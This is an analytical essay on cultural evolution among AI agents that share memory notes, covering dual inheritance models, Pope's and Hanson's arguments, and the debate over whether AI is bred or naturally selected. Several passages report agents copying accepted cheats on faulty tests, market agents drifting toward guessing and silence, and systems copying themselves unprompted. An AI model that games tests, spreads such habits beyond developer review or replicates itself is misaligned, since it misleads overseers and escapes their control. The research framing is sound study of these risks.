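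Identical weights also remove the protection that a mixed population has. Suppose β is 0.8 for agents built on one model and zero for those built on another, and review removes 35 percent of the notes that contain a habit. In an evenly mixed population, β averages 0.4 and a rare habit declines by 9 percent a generation. If every agent uses the first model, the habit grows by 17 percent a generation.

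So this difference from people makes divergence more likely to reach every agent once it starts, unless the developer happened to choose a resistant model. Customers and developers switch between models, which is a kind of selection on weights, but this happens between releases and not during a run.

### Starting again from the weights

Every run starts from the same weights, much as every baby starts without any culture. Unlike a baby, though, a new agent can already write and program, and it has habits that pull its behaviour back toward the model's defaults.

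De Marzo and colleagues measured how often agents on the wiki replaced a form they had seen with one they had not. Agents that saw only "#4" on a page wrote "R4" 5 percent of the time, and agents that saw only "confirmed" wrote it in capitals 14 percent of the time. If each new set of agents dropped an inherited habit at these rates and no agent reinvented it, 60 percent of agents would still have the habit after ten sets at the lower rate, and 22 percent at the higher one.

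Habits that go against the model's inclinations should therefore fade faster than they would among people. When the model is already inclined towards a habit, that inclination makes divergence more likely. GPT-5.6 Luna's agents, for example, were inclined to cheat before they had anything to copy.

An agent's own recent habits give it less protection. When an agent's earlier wording differed from the majority on the page, the agent followed the majority 77 percent of the time for near-synonyms and about half the time for coined names and typing habits.

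### Weights made from human culture

A language model's weights differ from genes in that they contain cultural material such as proverbs and recipes. Brinkmann and colleagues describe language models as models of human culture because the models learn from so much human text. Le goes further and counts training on another model's output as social learning, in which the learner rebuilds a skill from someone else's behaviour, and this would make the weights partly cultural.

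Genetic and cultural inheritance aren't perfectly separate in people either. *Cultural Evolution of Cognitive Tools in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Hallgren, 2025) draws on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argues that people acquire even imitation and language through culture rather than inheriting them as ready-made instincts. A model's weights may be more like an educated adult's mind than a genome.

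A note need not contain a whole idea if it can bring out one that the weights already hold. The notes from overworked agents shifted political views even though they rarely mentioned politics. Agents can therefore diverge in familiar human directions more easily than a newborn population with no culture could. The human text used in training also contains plenty of disapproval of cheating, so it could encourage or discourage any particular habit.

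A system can also acquire habits that don't come from people. Brinkmann and colleagues point to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying human games and found strategies that surpassed those of its creators. A language model may likewise learn tricks through reinforcement learning that no person wrote down.

### An objective that stops acting

Selection continues to act on people for as long as they have children, whereas a training objective stops acting once training ends.

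Lo and Zhao's model shows why that matters. Individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions leads to offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p and a lineage chooses it with frequency f, the growth the lineage loses per generation, compared with the best possible choice, is

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The loss R is zero when f equals p. Suppose p is 0.9, but individuals improve themselves using a faulty test that favours an f of 0.6. R is then about 0.23, so the lineage typically grows by about 20 percent less per generation than it could. Trying more variants only brings f to 0.6 sooner, while the lineage's score on the faulty test keeps rising.

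In this model, natural selection acts on the actual number of offspring and can correct the population, though perhaps slowly. Agents with fixed weights have no such correction unless customers leave or developers step in, so lasting divergence is more likely among them than among people.

### Notes that developers can delete

A developer who controls a memory store can come close to reading everything the agents believe and to removing one belief from all of them overnight. No government can do either with its citizens, so divergence should be less likely among agents than among people.

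The advantage depends on someone checking in time. The wiki's moderator eventually deleted almost everything the agents wrote, but a typical page stayed up for longer than 180 agents running one after another. OpenAI didn't own the wiki, and an outsider could have edited it without access to the model.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that risk assessments should examine the system around a model as well as the model itself. This makes sense for agents with shared memory, because the same weights can be safe with one store of notes and unsafe with another.

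### Pope's argument about culture

Some AI safety researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly grow while the methods that controlled its aims stop working. They often cite human evolution, in which people became more capable very quickly and stopped pursuing genetic fitness.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that culture caused the jump in human capabilities and that AI training has no equivalent. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Without culture, all that learning is lost at death. Pope estimates that if culture saves even one ten-thousandth of it, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI developers already put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep what it learns, so they can't make a similar gain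 by starting to save learning that was previously lost.

Shared memory weakens this argument because deployed agents lose what they learn, and memory files can preserve some of it. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, gives the example of explaining something new to GPT-4 and then opening a new chat, where the model no longer has that information.

It is unclear how much agents gain from sharing what they learn. Jha and colleagues found no reliable gain from copying, and Liu's chains of agents lost between a fifth and a half of what they had learned from experience. But Lo and Zhao cite an announcement by OpenAI that roughly 10,000 agents shared intermediate findings and in about 88 hours reached a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The result is impressive, but there was no comparison group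 of agents that could not share.

Pope foresaw something similar. He considers AI systems that refine their own training data riskier than other routes to fast progress, because models get their values mostly from data, and he concedes that this route is more like human culture. He still thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. His argument is less reassuring if the model is trained on a cheat that was accepted, since it would then tend to cheat in similar situations.

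Pope argues that modern people are not ancient people placed in new surroundings, because each person learns afresh throughout life. In his view, human use of contraception is therefore not an example of a trained system going wrong on new inputs. But an agent that reads its predecessors' notes is a trained system receiving new inputs, since its weights are fixed. If Pope is right, falling birth rates are poor evidence about whether such agents will go wrong, though they still could.

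The reply also disputes his history. Other animals pass information to their young through imitation, hormones and structures such as beaver dams, so evolution could have increased the amount passed on if nothing more was required. Culture may instead have been a second search process, with its own direction, that began when ideas started to spread between brains. Pope's conclusion depends on understanding what happened, and the reply argues that we don't. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* adds that his standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases.

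One commenter on the reply questions whether people departed from fitness at all, given that there are about eight billion humans and at most 300,000 chimpanzees. Culture did help humans reproduce very successfully for a long time. Today's birth rates still reduce fitness, but this history suggests that a second channel of inheritance can help for thousands of generations before it does harm.

Pope is right that the analogy proves nothing unless the mechanism carries over. In this case it partly does.

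### Hanson's hope for competition

Robin Hanson worries about drift in a third sense, the movement of whole cultures away from norms that would sustain them. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that human cultures now change faster internally, face weaker selection and differ less from one another than they did centuries ago. He cites falling fertility as one apparent consequence.

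Hanson sees no reason why digital minds would have a very different natural rate of drift from humans, since they would take their norms from people. But he expects them to face much stronger selection. If people can copy digital workers faster than the economy grows, wages should fall to subsistence, and groups with costly norms would fail. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, on Overcoming Bias, he hopes capitalism could select AI cultures strongly enough to end the drift, provided people neither protect AI systems from the market nor force them to keep human values.

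The simulated market shows that competition can hold agents to a standard, but the standard is whatever the market rewards. Agents fined for errors stayed close to their task, while agents charged for tokens ended up guessing. A commenter makes a related objection to Hanson, that "adaptive" can mean profitable for an AI's owner, good at spreading, or good for people, and these can conflict.

The market is only a partial test of Hanson's idea, because it removed individual agents from a single population. Hanson thinks norms improve mainly when whole cultures compete, since an individual can't easily depart from norms that everyone around them shares. In a closer test, several groups would each have a separate memory store, and whole groups could go bankrupt.

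### Breeding or natural selection

Hanson assumes that selection will act on AI systems. Researchers disagree about whether it already does. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition would favour selfish AI systems. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs. According to its abstract, reproduced in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more, and people can select for docility. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could be very dangerous.

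Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), make a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but think the ecosystem scenario is close. They object that farmers select animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect who is in control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence. Many people also copy and modify open models for their own purposes.

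In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. He also thinks that many breeders with different aims are still breeders, and that their varied tastes make one selfish type less likely to take over. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues respond that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that some systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and that the stakes justify acting early.

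The stakes may justify precautions, but they aren't evidence that selection is under way. Müller and colleagues themselves say the self-copying is not yet a result of evolution.

The market experiment partly supports each side. Its agents were domesticated by Boudry's criterion, because people wrote the payment rule and the program that replaced bankrupt agents. Breeding still produced agents that were wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues note that this resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks describes, although no agent was pursuing its own interest.

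Both sides write mainly about AI systems that reproduce. But agents' notes can vary, pass from agent to agent and survive at different rates while the weights stay the same and under the developer's control. A habit stored in shared memory that no one reviews can therefore evolve outside the developer's control, even though the model does not. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want central control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete". That rule would not cover the notes if it applied only to copies of models.

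### Does the theory predict divergence?

Dual inheritance theory gives the conditions under which a harmful habit can spread, but it doesn't predict that one will. In the simplified model, the condition is that (1 − s)(1 + β) exceeds 1, and experimenters have to measure both s and β. Because the theory allows any value of either, it can't be refuted by observing whether agents diverge.

Hallgren's model of how agents share tools has the same weakness. In it, the change in a tool's popularity is the sum of selection, transmission and innovation, minus decay. With so many adjustable terms, the model could fit almost any history. Hallgren presents it as a framework for design, not a tested theory.

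The theory is easier to refute once the numbers are known. If β is 0.4 and review deletes 90 percent of the notes that contain a habit, the habit should disappear unless agents keep reinventing it. If it kept spreading through the notes anyway, the model would be wrong. Le's prediction of how many rare words would disappear could likewise have been proved wrong.

### Do agents simply follow examples?

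A simpler explanation, which needs no theory of culture, is that language models tend to continue whatever pattern is in their context, so they cheat if the context contains an example of cheating.

Much of the evidence fits. When Vaid showed a successful cheat to agents working alone, without saying who wrote it, the number who cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Saying that it was a teammate's accepted work made no difference. In another experiment, 72 of 84 agents copied a cheat presented as their own earlier attempt, compared with 84 of 84 when it was presented as a teammate's. So most of the effect did not require another agent. The wiki's agents also chose which page to write on largely by how much of the list of recent edits it filled, regardless of how many agents had used it before.

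Mere imitation can't be the whole explanation, though. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying among GPT-4.1 agents from 86 to 44 percent, although the cheat was still there. Vaid also trained a probe, a program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when a small open model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where working alone scores 0 and explicit permission scores 1, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the label registers as permission.

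A broader version of the simpler account is enough to explain cases with a single handover, such as the planted cheats and the notes from overworked agents. In this version, models respond to what they read, including labels and warnings. Dual inheritance theory adds little except vocabulary in these cases.

The simpler account works less well over many generations. It doesn't predict how fast variety will disappear when agents read only 20 notes, or how many founding families will survive 50 random replacements. In the market, agents never saw one another's work, so they had no examples to follow. Each agent followed its own prompt, and only the record of which prompts survived explains why those prompts came to require silence.

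Research on how language models respond to context can supply a value for β, which researchers can then use in models of cultural change to calculate what happens after many rounds of copying. But most of those calculations concern culture alone, and would be the same wherever the agents' weights came from. The "dual" part of the theory matters only where the two channels affect each other, as when the weights shift wording back toward the model's own style or when developers train a model on notes.
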